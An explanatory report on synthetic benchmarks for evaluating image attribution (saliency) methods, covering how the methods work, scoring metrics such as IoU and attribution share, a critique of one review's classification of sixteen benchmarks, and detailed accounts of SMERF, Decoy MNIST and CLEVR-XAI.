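# Simple shapes, composed objects and photographs in synthetic benchmarks for image attribution methods

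## What an attribution method does and why it is tested on made-up images

An attribution method, also called a saliency method, gives each pixel or region of an image a score for its influence on a model's output. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes in the colour values of an image's pixels and returns one score for every class it has learned, such as "cat" or "bicycle". The class with the highest score is its prediction. The classifier computes these scores with millions of learned weights, and nobody can tell from the weights which part of a particular picture mattered, so an attribution method estimates this. The method's output is an attribution map, an image of scores that people usually display as a heatmap over the original picture.

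Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest that when a network predicts a condition from a scan, a map could show the doctor which part of the scan led to the result. The map helps only if it correctly shows what the network relied on, and different methods often return different maps for the same network and image. Synthetic benchmarks are meant to show which maps are right, using images that researchers construct so that they know in advance where the evidence lies. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, counted sixteen such proposals for images, which together had tested 32 explanation methods.

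### Three families of methods

Most of the methods in these tests are gradient-based, build on class activation maps, or perturb the image.

Gradient-based methods work backwards from the class score to the pixels. The oldest, usually called Gradient, comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). It computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly, and keeps the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. This takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses. Gradient's weakness is that it measures only the effect of slight changes. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one input that climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is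 zero, so Gradient gives the input no credit, even though it is the function's only input.

Their own method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this problem by using a baseline, usually a black image. It blends gradually from the baseline to the real image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between its real value and its baseline value. The attributions then add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on the baseline. In the one-input example, the input correctly gets a score of 1. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and passes it back layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution, until the whole score has reached the pixels.

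Class activation maps are designed for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid showing where in the image the filter responded. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) normally uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score over that map, adds the weighted maps together, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "cat" marks the cat and the map for "dog" marks the dog, whereas maps from two other gradient-based methods looked nearly the same for both classes. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid has only 14 by 14 cells, so the stretched map is blurry and will spill over the edges of a small shape however well the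 method works.

Perturbation-based methods change the image and observe the network's output. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how much the prediction changes; in *A Benchmark Study* (2026), the patch was 10 by 10 pixels and moved ten pixels at each step. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, creates random variants of it, and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses, with one coefficient per patch. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) lays thousands of random masks over the image and scores each pixel by the average class score over the versions in which it stayed visible. These methods are easy to apply because they don't need access to the inside of the network. But images with parts hidden are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the network's training data, so its response to them may be erratic.

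Most of these methods are nearly a decade old or older, but they are still in everyday use. *A Benchmark Study* ran eleven methods, including Grad-CAM and occlusion, on both a convolutional network and a transformer, which is a newer type of network.

### Why photographs give no answer key

The obvious way to test a map is to have a person draw a box around the object in a photograph and check whether the attribution falls inside the box. Many papers do this. *Extremal Contours* (2025), for instance, compared maps with human annotations on 100 images from each of two standard photograph collections, ImageNet and COCO.

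Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, explain the flaw with a picture of a baseball bat. A network that labels the picture "baseball bat" may have used the bat, or it may instead have used the player and the glove, which tend to appear with bats in its training photographs. If it used the player and the glove, a map that correctly marks them scores zero against the box, while a map that wrongly marks the bat gets full marks.

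Earlier findings support this worry. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) recounts that good classifiers miss a cow when it stands on a beach, and report a herd of sheep in a green, hilly landscape that contains none. People want attribution methods largely to catch such models, and these are the cases in which the box gives the wrong answer.

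Inspecting the map by eye does not help either. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, points out that an odd-looking map can come from a faulty method or from a faithful method applied to a flawed model, and that the viewer cannot tell which. A sensible-looking map can also mislead, since a bad method may happen to mark the object while the model uses something else.

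One could also test the map directly against the model, without relying on human expectations. Petsiuk and colleagues do this with a deletion score, which measures how quickly the class probability falls as pixels are removed in order of their attribution. A quick fall counts in the method's favour. But the probability may fall because the evidence has gone, or because the network was never trained on images with grey gaps. Petsiuk and colleagues also describe a problem with the reverse procedure, in which pixels are added one after another to a plain canvas. If the first region to appear happens to be oval, the network may predict "balloon". Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no experimental test they could think of separated faults in the model from faults in the method and side effects of altering the image, so they argued from axioms instead.

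The online catalogue of evaluation metrics run by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, calls an attribution's agreement with what people expect *plausibility* and its agreement with what the model does *fidelity*. Comparing attributions with boxes on photographs measures plausibility, while synthetic benchmarks aim to measure fidelity.

### The steps of a synthetic test

Kim and colleagues turned the bat photograph into a toy. On a small black image, a letter stands for the bat and two white boxes stand for the player and the glove. Whoever builds the images can decide that only the boxes determine the label, and then a correct map has to mark the boxes and leave the letter alone. Other benchmarks use other elements, from plain shapes through objects built of parts to whole photographs, but they all go through the same steps:

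1. Make images that contain an element which determines the label, usually along with distractors, which are elements that should not affect the prediction.
2. Train a model on these images, or take an existing one that can already handle them.
3. Run the attribution method on the model's predictions.
4. Compare each map with the ground truth, the attribution that the benchmark counts as correct.

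The weak point is between the first two steps, because the makers control the images and the labels but not what the network learns from them. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) therefore separates two notions of ground truth: the features responsible for the label when the data were generated, and the features that influence the model's prediction. This report calls the first *designed evidence* and the second *used evidence*. An attribution method can only be expected to find used evidence.

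The designed evidence and the evidence a network uses can differ even in a very simple dataset. Suppose half the images contain a triangle, the other half contain a circle, and the label is the name of the shape. The designed evidence is then the shape in each image. But a network could reach perfect accuracy by detecting triangles and predicting "circle" whenever there is none. The circle would then have no influence on the prediction, so a correct map would leave it blank and fail the benchmark.

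High accuracy therefore does not prove that a model uses the evidence it was meant to use, although the DFKI catalogue names that inference as the central assumption of this kind of test. A better check is to intervene by removing one element from the image and recording how the model's output changes. In a photograph, this would leave a gap that somebody would have to fill with invented pixels, whereas the makers of a synthetic image can redraw the scene without the element.

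### The recurring scores

Three scores turn up again and again in the fourth step, under various names. A small invented example shows how they work.

Take a black image of 10 by 10 pixels with two rectangles in it, each of ten pixels (2 by 5). The model relies on the left rectangle, so those ten pixels are the ground truth, and the right rectangle is a distractor. An attribution method returns the following map:

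- left rectangle: eight pixels score 6, two score 0
- right rectangle: two pixels score 5, eight score 4
- background: ten pixels score 1, the other seventy score 0

The scores add up to 100.

If the ground truth contains K pixels, we can take the K pixels with the highest scores and calculate the fraction that lie inside the ground truth. Arras and colleagues call this fraction relevance rank accuracy. Here, the ten highest-scoring pixels are the eight 6s and the two 5s. Eight of the ten lie inside, so the accuracy is 8/10 = 0.8.

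**Intersection over union (IoU)** compares the ground truth with a mask made of the map's pixels above some cut-off. It is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. With the same ten top pixels as the mask, the overlap is 8 and the combined area is 12, so IoU is 0.67. When the mask and the ground truth are the same size, as here, IoU adds no information to the hit fraction h, because it always equals h/(2 − h). A different cut-off can change IoU a lot. Selvaraju and colleagues kept every pixel above 15% of the maximum when they turned maps into boxes. That rule would keep 28 pixels of this map and lower IoU to 8/30, or 0.27.

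**Attribution share** is the attribution inside the ground truth divided by the total over the whole image. If the total is 100 and 48 of it falls inside the ground truth, the share is 0.48. Papers call this relevance mass accuracy, attribution focus level, Focus or Attr%.

So the same map scores 0.67 on IoU and 0.48 on attribution share. Kim and colleagues use 0.5 as a rough pass mark for both, so the map passes on IoU and fails on attribution share. The scores differ because the right-hand rectangle holds 42% of all the attribution but only two of the top ten pixels, and IoU is computed from those ten alone.

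Kim and colleagues constructed a more extreme example of this. Every pixel of the relevant object scores 1, every pixel of an irrelevant object scores 0.8, and the background scores almost nothing. IoU is 1 for the relevant object and 0 for the irrelevant one, as if the method had ignored the second object, but the objects' attribution shares are 0.75 and 0.24. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, attribution shifted away from the relevant objects as they added more objects to the image. This shift was visible in the shares but hardly at all in IoU. The choice of metric mattered less when Arras and colleagues compared ten methods, since rank accuracy and mass accuracy put them in largely the same order.

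The two scores can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the method had put all 100 points on two pixels of the left rectangle, the attribution share would be 1, but the hit fraction would be only about 0.27, with ties broken at random. Whether that is a bad map depends on the model. As Arras and colleagues note, a classifier may well rely on only part of an object, and then a score that rewards covering all of it is too strict.

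One weakness of attribution share is that it depends on how the map was prepared. Many methods return positive and negative values for each colour channel, which must be combined into one non-negative number per pixel. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining them and found that summing the squares of the channel values suited mass accuracy best. This is unsurprising, because squaring makes large values larger relative to small ones. Squaring every score in the example map raises its attribution share from 0.48 to 0.61 without changing the order of the pixels. A share is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reports how the channel values were combined.

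A score means little without its chance level, the score that a random or uniform map would get. For attribution share, the chance level is the fraction of the image that the ground truth covers, which is 0.1 in the example but would be 0.25 if the element filled a quarter of the picture. Raw scores from benchmarks with elements of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

Scoring above chance is also a weak test. Kim and colleagues include among their baselines an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the model. In the example the rectangles are two pixels thick, so all their pixels lie on an edge, and an edge detector would mark both rectangles evenly.

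| Score | Example map | Random or uniform map | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits among top ten | 0.80 | 0.10 | about 0.50 |
| IoU (top ten pixels) | 0.67 | about 0.05 | about 0.33 |
| Attribution share | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

On attribution share the example map beats chance nearly five times over, and still comes out slightly behind the edge detector.

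## Telling simple, complex and real-world elements apart

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reviewed sixteen benchmarks in February 2026. These benchmarks use very different evaluation elements, which are the things in an image that an attribution map should or should not highlight. The reviewers sort the elements into simple figures, complex figures and real-world images. These types are useful as a first guide, but several benchmarks fit them badly, and the reviewers place one benchmark under two types.

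### The three types and their members

Simple figures are mostly flat geometric shapes such as squares, circles and triangles, and sometimes letters. Ross and colleagues (2017) used the smallest images, grids of 5 by 5 coloured pixels. A model can classify these by either of two rules, one about the four corner pixels and one about the middle three pixels of the top row. Guidotti (2021), Mamalakis and colleagues (2022), Tjoa and Guan (2022), and Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) also built tests from simple figures, as did Kim and colleagues with their letter and white boxes.

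By the review's definition, complex figures usually consist of several polygons or abstract shapes that together approximate a real object but are not photographic. The clearest case is FunnyBirds (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), a set of artificial birds with separate beaks, wings and other parts. Oramas and colleagues (2018) drew artificial flowers that differ mainly in the colour of the petals or the stem. The review also counts two benchmarks made from photographs as complex. Yang and Kim (*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, 2019) cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into photographs of scenes. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, 2021) altered photographs of birds, for example by blurring the edges or adding a watermark.

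Real-world images are whole pictures from ordinary datasets such as ImageNet. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), Arias-Duart and colleagues (2022) and Fresz and colleagues (2024) all arrange several pictures in a grid, typically two by two, and check whether the attribution falls in the right cells. The fifth benchmark in this category is BlockMNIST, from *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021), whose images show a handwritten digit and a meaningless block, one above the other.

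The table below groups the benchmarks by the labels in the review's table. A random position means the element can appear anywhere in the image, while a predefined one means the layout has fixed slots. A compositional background is a natural image, a texture or a collection of other objects behind the element. Binary ground truth only marks each pixel as relevant or irrelevant. Relative ground truth specifies which of two things should receive more attribution, and multivalue ground truth gives each pixel or part its own score, or at least a plus or minus sign.

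| Benchmarks | Element | Position | Background | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Simple | Predefined | None | Binary |
| Guidotti; Kim and colleagues | Simple | Random | Uniform | Binary |
| Mamalakis and colleagues | Simple | Random | Uniform | Multivalue (sign only) |
| Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover | Simple | Random | Uniform | Multivalue |
| Tjoa and Guan | Simple | Random | Compositional | Binary |
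| Oramas and colleagues; Arras and colleagues | Complex | Random | Uniform | Binary |
| Yang and Kim | Complex | Random | Compositional | Relative |
| Hesse and colleagues (FunnyBirds) | Complex | Random | Compositional | Multivalue |
| Zhou and colleagues | Complex | Random | Compositional | Binary |
| Böhle and colleagues; Rao and colleagues; Arias-Duart and colleagues; Fresz and colleagues; Shah and colleagues | Real-world | Predefined | None | Binary |

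Three types of element, two of position and three of background would allow eighteen combinations. Only six of them occur.

### Cases that fit badly

CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras and colleagues, shows computer-rendered solids on a grey plane. The review's text mentions rendered 3D shapes under simple figures, and its bar chart matches this, with seven simple, four complex and five real-world benchmarks. The review's table instead classifies CLEVR-XAI as complex, which makes the counts six simple, five complex and five real-world.

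The text is closer to the reviewers' definitions, since a plain solid isn't built from pieces and doesn't approximate any particular real object. But the scenes are more demanding, because each image contains three to ten solids under varying light, and they often partly hide one another. This may be why the benchmark got its second label. The names of its two subsets, CLEVR-XAI-simple and CLEVR-XAI-complex, don't indicate how complex the images are, since both subsets use the same 10,000 images and differ only in the questions the model has to answer. A simple question asks about one object, while a complex one may require the model to count or compare several.

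BlockMNIST has the opposite problem, because its digits are real data but look simple. They come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so they are real in the sense that people wrote them. But each digit is a few light strokes on a dark background, which looks much more like Kim and colleagues' letter than like a photograph of a cat. The meaningless block contains a square with two diagonals, which is as plain as any figure in the simple group. Shah and colleagues call the dataset "semi-real". Its layout of fixed slots is probably why it is grouped with the photo grids.

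The two benchmarks made from photographs do not fit the definition of a complex figure, because their elements or surroundings are photographic. Both teams call their data "semi-natural". The data counts as complex only under a looser definition, in which a complex figure is anything that approximates a real object or that somebody has assembled or altered, as long as it is not an untouched photograph.

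The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues hardly fits even the looser definition. Four of its five alterations add no object. They blur the rim of the picture, darken its centre, shift the colours in a vertical stripe, or fill a stripe with noise, so the element is just an altered region of the photograph. The fifth adds a watermark that reads "IMG" followed by four digits, and the review elsewhere counts text as a simple figure. Only the watermark has a random position, although the review lists the whole benchmark as random. The watermark's ground truth is still fixed, because it covers the entire rectangle in which the watermark can land.

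The review's passage on element types appears to swap these two benchmarks. It credits Zhou and colleagues with pasting in segmented objects and Yang and Kim with modifying images. The review's passage on backgrounds describes Yang and Kim correctly, as does the later framework paper by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues. The swap doesn't affect the counts, since both benchmarks are labelled "complex".

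### Does the type of element determine the rest?

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also measured how closely the columns of their table go together. They used Cramér's V, a measure of association between two sets of categories. It runs from 0, when knowing one category tells you nothing about the other, to 1, when one of them completely determines the other. The formula is

V = √( χ² / (n(k − 1)) )

where n is the number of papers and k is the number of categories in whichever set has fewer. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the actual counts lie from those one would expect if the two sets were unrelated.

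Five of the sixteen benchmarks use real-world images and six have predefined positions. If type and position were unrelated, about 5 × 6 / 16 = 1.9 benchmarks would have both, but all five real-world benchmarks have predefined positions. For each combination of type and position, χ² takes the squared gap between the actual and expected counts, divided by the expected count. These values add up to 12.4. Because position has only two categories, Cramér's V is √(12.4 / 16) = 0.88. It would be exactly 1 without the benchmark by Ross and colleagues, which uses simple coloured pixels but also has predefined positions.

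A benchmark is reusable, or "generalizable" in the review's wording, if people can build the test from their own dataset. The five real-world benchmarks are the only reusable ones among the sixteen, so type and reusability are perfectly associated (V = 1.0). The reviewers take this to suggest that a benchmark needs real-world images to be reusable.

Sixteen papers are too few to support that claim. Four of the five real-world benchmarks are grids, and the fifth, BlockMNIST, is a stack of two blocks. The same five papers are also the reusable ones, so V cannot show whether the photographs or the grid make a test reusable. The grid seems the better explanation, since any labelled pictures can fill its cells. The overlap also comes partly from the definition of reusability, because a reusable test must accept the user's own images, and most people who want to test an image classifier will have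 photographs.

The values also depend on how one labels the borderline cases. The review's table contains everything needed to recalculate them:

| Labelling | Type and reusability | Type and position |
|---|---|---|
| As in the review's table | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| CLEVR-XAI counts as simple | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| BlockMNIST counts as simple | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Yang and Kim, and Zhou and colleagues, count as real-world | 0.76 | 0.63 |
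| Both of the last two changes | 0.60 | 0.51 |

So the disagreement over CLEVR-XAI is harmless here, but the other cases matter a great deal. If the types were shuffled at random among these sixteen papers, V would typically be around 0.37 because the sample is so small. The reviewers draw a link in their dependency diagram wherever V exceeds 0.4, which isn't much higher. The original values of 0.88 and 1.0 are far too large to be due to chance. They reflect a real pattern in the table, but that pattern depends on a handful of papers with the same design and on a decision about what to call a photograph.

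Reusability is open to dispute. The review lists Zhou and colleagues' benchmark as non-reusable, yet they present their procedure as general, apply it to text as well as images, and recommend that developers try an attribution method on such modified data before analysing their actual model. If their benchmark counts as both real-world and reusable, and Yang and Kim's as real-world only, V for type and reusability rises back to 0.88. The idea that reusable tests tend to use photographs therefore holds up fairly well. The link between photographs and fixed positions is weaker and looks more like a habit among benchmark makers than a constraint, since Yang and Kim were already placing photographed objects at random locations in 2019.

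More papers would help. Dembinsky and colleagues found 119 references for evaluation against datasets with a known ground truth, although their count includes human annotations and isn't limited to images. They classify tests by how strongly each one depends on, or interferes with, the model and the data. All sixteen image benchmarks would fall into the same category on that scale, regardless of what their elements look like.

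### Three questions to ask instead

Borderline cases are hard to label mostly because a single label has to cover the element, its surroundings and its placement. A benchmark is easier to describe if each of these is treated separately. The first step is to identify the element, which depends on the task. In Yang and Kim's images, a pasted dog is the designed evidence for a model that classifies objects, but a distractor for a model that classifies scenes.

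A description of an element's appearance should say whether it is a flat shape, a rendered solid, an object made of parts, a photographed object, or an alteration to part of a picture. It should also give the element's size and its contrast with the surroundings, because these affect how much it stands out. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that visually prominent ground-truth structures, such as artificial lesions inserted into medical images, may inflate the scores of attribution methods. A method that marks whatever is conspicuous would do well on such a test, much as the edge detector did in the example with two rectangles. Adding a distractor that is as conspicuous as the evidence removes this advantage.

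An element's appearance does not determine how its ground truth is obtained. FunnyBirds derives the importance of a wing by removing it from the image, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues apply the same procedure to much plainer black-and-white images in their framework paper.

A benchmark's background needs to be considered separately from its elements. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on crowded drawings from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Its elements are as simple as those of any benchmark in the review, but finding a small triangle in a crowd is a very different task from finding one on a black canvas. Some of the shapes are made tiny to challenge methods that return coarse, blob-like maps.

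Benchmarks also differ in whether the background can give away the label. The Waldo test uses different backgrounds for training and testing, so a model cannot succeed by memorising which background goes with which shape. CLEVR-XAI uses the same grey plane in every image. Yang and Kim pair every type of object with every type of scene equally often, so neither predicts the other. Ordinary photographs have no such controls.

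One way to tell the elements apart is to ask who decided where each one goes. If the makers of the benchmark placed an element, they know its exact outline. In a grid of photographs, they chose only which cell a cat photograph goes in, and the photographer decided where the cat is within it. The ground truth is therefore the whole cell, and an attribution map that marks the sofa beside the cat scores as well as one that marks the cat. Asking who chose the position is more useful than the review's distinction between random and predefined positions. BlockMNIST, for instance, fits both categories, because its two slots are predefined but the digit is assigned to one of them at random.

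With these questions the awkward cases become easy to describe:

| Benchmark | Look of the element | Surroundings | Who placed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | Rendered solid | Grey plane with other solids | Makers, at random |
| BlockMNIST | Handwritten digit | Block with a square and diagonals | Makers, in one of two slots at random |
| Yang and Kim | Photographed object | Photographed scene | Makers, at random |
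| Zhou and colleagues | Blur, darkening, colour shift, noise or text | Photograph of a bird | Makers, in a set region |
| *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* | Flat shape, sometimes tiny | Crowded drawing | Makers |
| Grid of photographs | Whole photograph | Other photographs | Makers chose the cell, photographers the contents |

Two benchmarks can be compared on one column only if they match in the other two. Suppose an attribution method does well on white squares against a black background and badly on dogs pasted into bedrooms. The dogs may be harder to find because they are photographic, or because the bedrooms are full of other things. Testing the method on white squares pasted into the same bedrooms, at the same size and in the same places as the dogs, would help separate the two explanations.

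## Building a test from simple shapes: does the method find the right place?

The simplest benchmarks test only whether a method highlights the right part of the image. Their ground truth is a binary mask, and researchers can generate as many images as they need.

### From shapes to a score

Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, built a typical test of this sort to evaluate h-Shap, an attribution method of their own. It takes six steps:

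1. Choose the shapes. Theirs are 10 by 10 pixels and have different colours, and some of them are crosses.
2. Write the labelling rule. An image is positive if it contains at least one cross, and negative otherwise.
3. Place the shapes at random. Each image measures 100 by 120 pixels and holds a random number of shapes that don't overlap.
4. Train a model to near-perfect accuracy. A small convolutional network classified more than 99% of the test images correctly.
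5. Derive the mask. Pixels on a cross get the value 1 and all others get 0.
6. Score the map. Teneggi and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines the fraction of highlighted pixels that lie on a cross with the fraction of cross pixels that the map highlights.

Placing the shapes at random prevents the network from learning a position instead of a shape. It also prevents a method from scoring well by always marking the middle of the picture, which works on many photographs. High accuracy matters because nobody knows what the network relied on when it got an image wrong. Teneggi and colleagues therefore score methods only on positive images that the network classified correctly.

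The test used 300 images with one cross and 300 with six. h-Shap did equally well on both sets, while the other methods did worse when there was only one cross. Part of that drop comes from the smaller target area. Six crosses cover at most 5% of the image and one cross less than 1%, so a map that highlights everything gets an F1 score of up to 0.1 with six crosses and under 0.02 with one.

Images with six crosses pose a different problem because the evidence is redundant. Removing one cross doesn't change the label, so occluding one patch at a time may show no effect anywhere, even though the mask includes all six crosses. h-Shap works well here because it assumes that some region of a positive image is enough on its own for a positive label, which is how the test assigns its labels.

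### When several rules fit the same labels

A labelling rule isn't enough to establish a ground truth, because a network may be able to classify the images by a different rule. The 5 by 5 images in Toy Color, a dataset from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), can be classified by either of two rules. In the first class, the four corner pixels are the same colour, and the middle three pixels of the top row are three different colours. In the second class, neither condition holds.

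Ross and colleagues trained a small network several times from different random starting points, and it consistently learned the corner rule. Both input gradients and LIME marked the corners. When the researchers penalised large gradients at the corner pixels during training, the network switched to the top-row rule, though over a wide range of penalty strengths it used a mixture of both rules. When they blocked both rules, it did no better than guessing.

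A mask of all seven pixels would be a poor ground truth for these networks, because a map that marked only the three top-row pixels would get an attribution share of 1 even if the network had used only the corners. A mask of the four corners would suit the normally trained network but not the penalised one, although both were given the same images.

Decoy MNIST, from the same paper, has a similar misleading cue. Ross and colleagues added a 4 by 4 grey patch to a random corner of each image of a handwritten digit. In the training images, the shade of the patch identifies the digit (it is 255 − 25*y* for the digit *y*), while in the test images the shade is random. The network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in testing, compared with 98% and 96% on the original digits. A network that used only the patch would get about 10% of the test images right, so this one must have used both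 the patch and the digit.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues treat the digit as the ground truth for Decoy MNIST. This is correct for a network that ignores the patch, such as the one Ross and colleagues trained with their penalty. For a network trained without the penalty, a map that marks the patch can be correct. On one test image, both LIME and gradients showed that the patch had caused such a network to classify a 7 as a 3.

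Guidotti (2021), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, avoids this uncertainty by generating a transparent classifier instead of training an opaque one. His images show a grid of square cells on a black background, and half of the images contain a particular pattern. The classifier looks for that pattern, so the evidence it uses is the evidence it was designed to use. In teex's *Generating image data with g.t. saliency maps*, a tutorial for a software library that includes this generator, the cells are red, green or blue, and the ground truth is a mask of the pattern. The drawback is that a pattern matcher isn't a neural network. It lacks the convolutional layers that Grad-CAM needs, and a method that explains it well could still fail on a network with millions of weights.

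In *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Tjoa and Guan drew the expected attribution map along with each image. Nine of the ten classes are shapes that resemble biological cells: circles that are plain or contain a bar or a plus sign, rectangles with borders of different colours, and circles with one, three or eight tails. The tenth class has no cell. In the expected map, the features that distinguish a class get the value 0.9, the rest of the cell gets 0.4 and the background gets 0. A pixel counts as a hit only if the attribution method puts it in the correct band of values.

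Tjoa and Guan tested eight existing methods on three standard networks, which reached average accuracies of 95% to 99%. Most methods had low recall, meaning they missed much of the area marked in the ground truth. They often highlighted edges and left the body of the cell blank. But a network can tell a plain circle from a circle with a bar without using the rest of the body, and Tjoa and Guan did not test whether their networks used it. They acknowledge that the choice of distinguishing features is open to human judgment. Recall may be low partly because the networks needed less of the cell than the ground truth marks.

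### SMERF and its twelve buckets

Kim and colleagues keep the trained network but make it much harder for the network to learn a different rule. Their benchmark, SMERF (Simulated Model Reasoning Evaluation Framework), uses black images of 64 by 64 pixels. These can contain three white elements at random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4 pixels).

Each image contains an A, a B or no letter, and each of the two boxes is either present or absent. This makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, which Kim and colleagues call buckets. Images in the same bucket contain the same elements in different places. The researchers label the buckets by seven different rules and train a separate network for each.

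| Rule | The label is 1 if... | Buckets used |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-FR | the large box is present | 12 |
| Simple-NR | the letter is B (0 if it is A) | 8 |
| Complex-FR | both boxes are present | 12 |
| Complex-CR1 | with a small box: the large box is present too; without one: the letter is B | 10 |
| Complex-CR2 | with a large box: the small box is present too; without one: the letter is B | 10 |
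| Complex-CR3 | with a small box: the letter is B; without one: the large box is present | 10 |
| Complex-CR4 | with a large box: the letter is B; without one: the small box is present | 10 |

NR, FR and CR mean no reliance, full reliance and conditional reliance on the boxes, which represent misleading context such as the player and glove around a baseball bat. Some rules use fewer than twelve buckets because they need a letter to produce a label, and some images have no letter.

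In Complex-FR, an image is positive only if both boxes are present, which makes three buckets positive and nine negative. Kim and colleagues generated 6,000 training images for each positive bucket and 2,000 for each negative one, giving 18,000 images of each label. After training, they tested the network on 500 new images from every bucket.

| Boxes present | Label | Accuracy by bucket | Highlight | Avoid |
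|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | Nothing | The letter, if present |
| Small only | 0 | 100% | Nothing | The letter, if present |
| Large only | 0 | 100% | Nothing | The letter, if present |
| Both | 1 | 96.8% to 100% | Both boxes | The letter, if present |

Testing each bucket separately works like an intervention. Images with only a small box differ from images with both boxes only in the large box, and adding it changes the network's answer from 0 to 1. The same comparison works for the small box. Adding a letter almost never changes the answer. A network that had learned to detect only one of the boxes would fail in at least one bucket. Nothing in Toy Color would reveal that a network uses only the corners.

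Overall accuracy would be a weaker check, because it can hide low accuracy in one bucket. Under Complex-CR3, the network averaged nearly 99% across its ten buckets but got only 90% right on images with both boxes and a B. Even perfect accuracy in every bucket shows only which elements matter, not which of their pixels matter. A network might recognise the large box from one long edge, and a correct map would then leave most of the box blank.

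The scoring can also pass a map that misses half of the rule. In a positive image under Complex-FR, the large box makes up 100 of the 116 relevant pixels and the small box the other 16. A map that marks the whole large box and ignores the small one gets an attribution share of 1. Its IoU is 100/132, or 0.76, if the 16 pixels needed to fill the mask lie outside both boxes. Both scores are well above the 0.5 mark. Scoring each box separately would reveal the omission.

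### What SMERF found

Kim and colleagues tested fifteen methods and variants. They calculated separate attribution shares for the relevant and irrelevant elements. A method passes in a bucket if the relevant share exceeds 0.5.

With one relevant element, most methods passed on average, except Gradient, SmoothGrad, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, while the last two discard negative signals travelling back through the network. Results varied a good deal around these averages, because attribution leaks to the irrelevant elements in images with more elements. Under both simple rules, only one variant of DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's activity on the image and on a reference image, passed in every bucket that mixed relevant and irrelevant elements.

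Under the five complex rules, the relevant share fell for every method. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT stayed close to the pass mark on average, while Grad-CAM dropped further. Among the 75 pairings of fifteen methods with five rules, the only one that passed in every mixed bucket was a variant of LRP under Complex-FR, which has only two such buckets. The share also fell from simple to complex rules with two larger standard networks and with networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. Placing photographs behind the shapes lowered the shares further.

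The methods had the most trouble with images that contained a large box and a B under Complex-CR2. The label is 0 whatever the letter is, because the large box is present and the small one is missing, so the ground truth is the large box alone. Thirteen of the fifteen methods had their lowest relevant share under this rule on these images, and most of them gave the letter more attribution than the box.

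Some of the letter's attribution may be legitimate. Removing the B from such an image doesn't change the label, but the B would make the label 1 if the box weren't there. Shapley values take this into account, because they average an element's effect over every order in which one could add the elements to an empty image. DeepSHAP, one of the tested methods, approximates them. Let *u* be the network's score for label 1 on an empty image, which can be anything from 0 to 1 because this rule gives empty images no label. There are two possible orders:

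- Letter first: the score goes from *u* to 1, and the box then takes it down to 0.
- Box first: the score goes from *u* to 0, and the letter then changes nothing.

The letter's average effect is (1 − *u*)/2 and the box's is −(1 + *u*)/2. Their absolute values add up to 1, so the box should get a share of (1 + *u*)/2, which is at least one half. A method based on Shapley values could therefore be right to give the letter a sizeable share, but it shouldn't give the letter more than the box.

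Kim and colleagues compared the Integrated Gradients maps for networks trained on different rules. All of the maps highlighted nearly every element, so a user studying an unfamiliar network could not have told from them which rule it followed.

### CLEVR-XAI: changing the question instead of the image

In SMERF, each network follows one rule, so testing another rule requires new training. CLEVR-XAI, by Arras and colleagues, instead uses a network that answers questions about an image. It is based on CLEVR, an existing collection of rendered scenes and questions. The scenes contain solids in three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours. The relevant object for the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" is the sphere, but it changes to a cube if the question is about a cube in the same scene.

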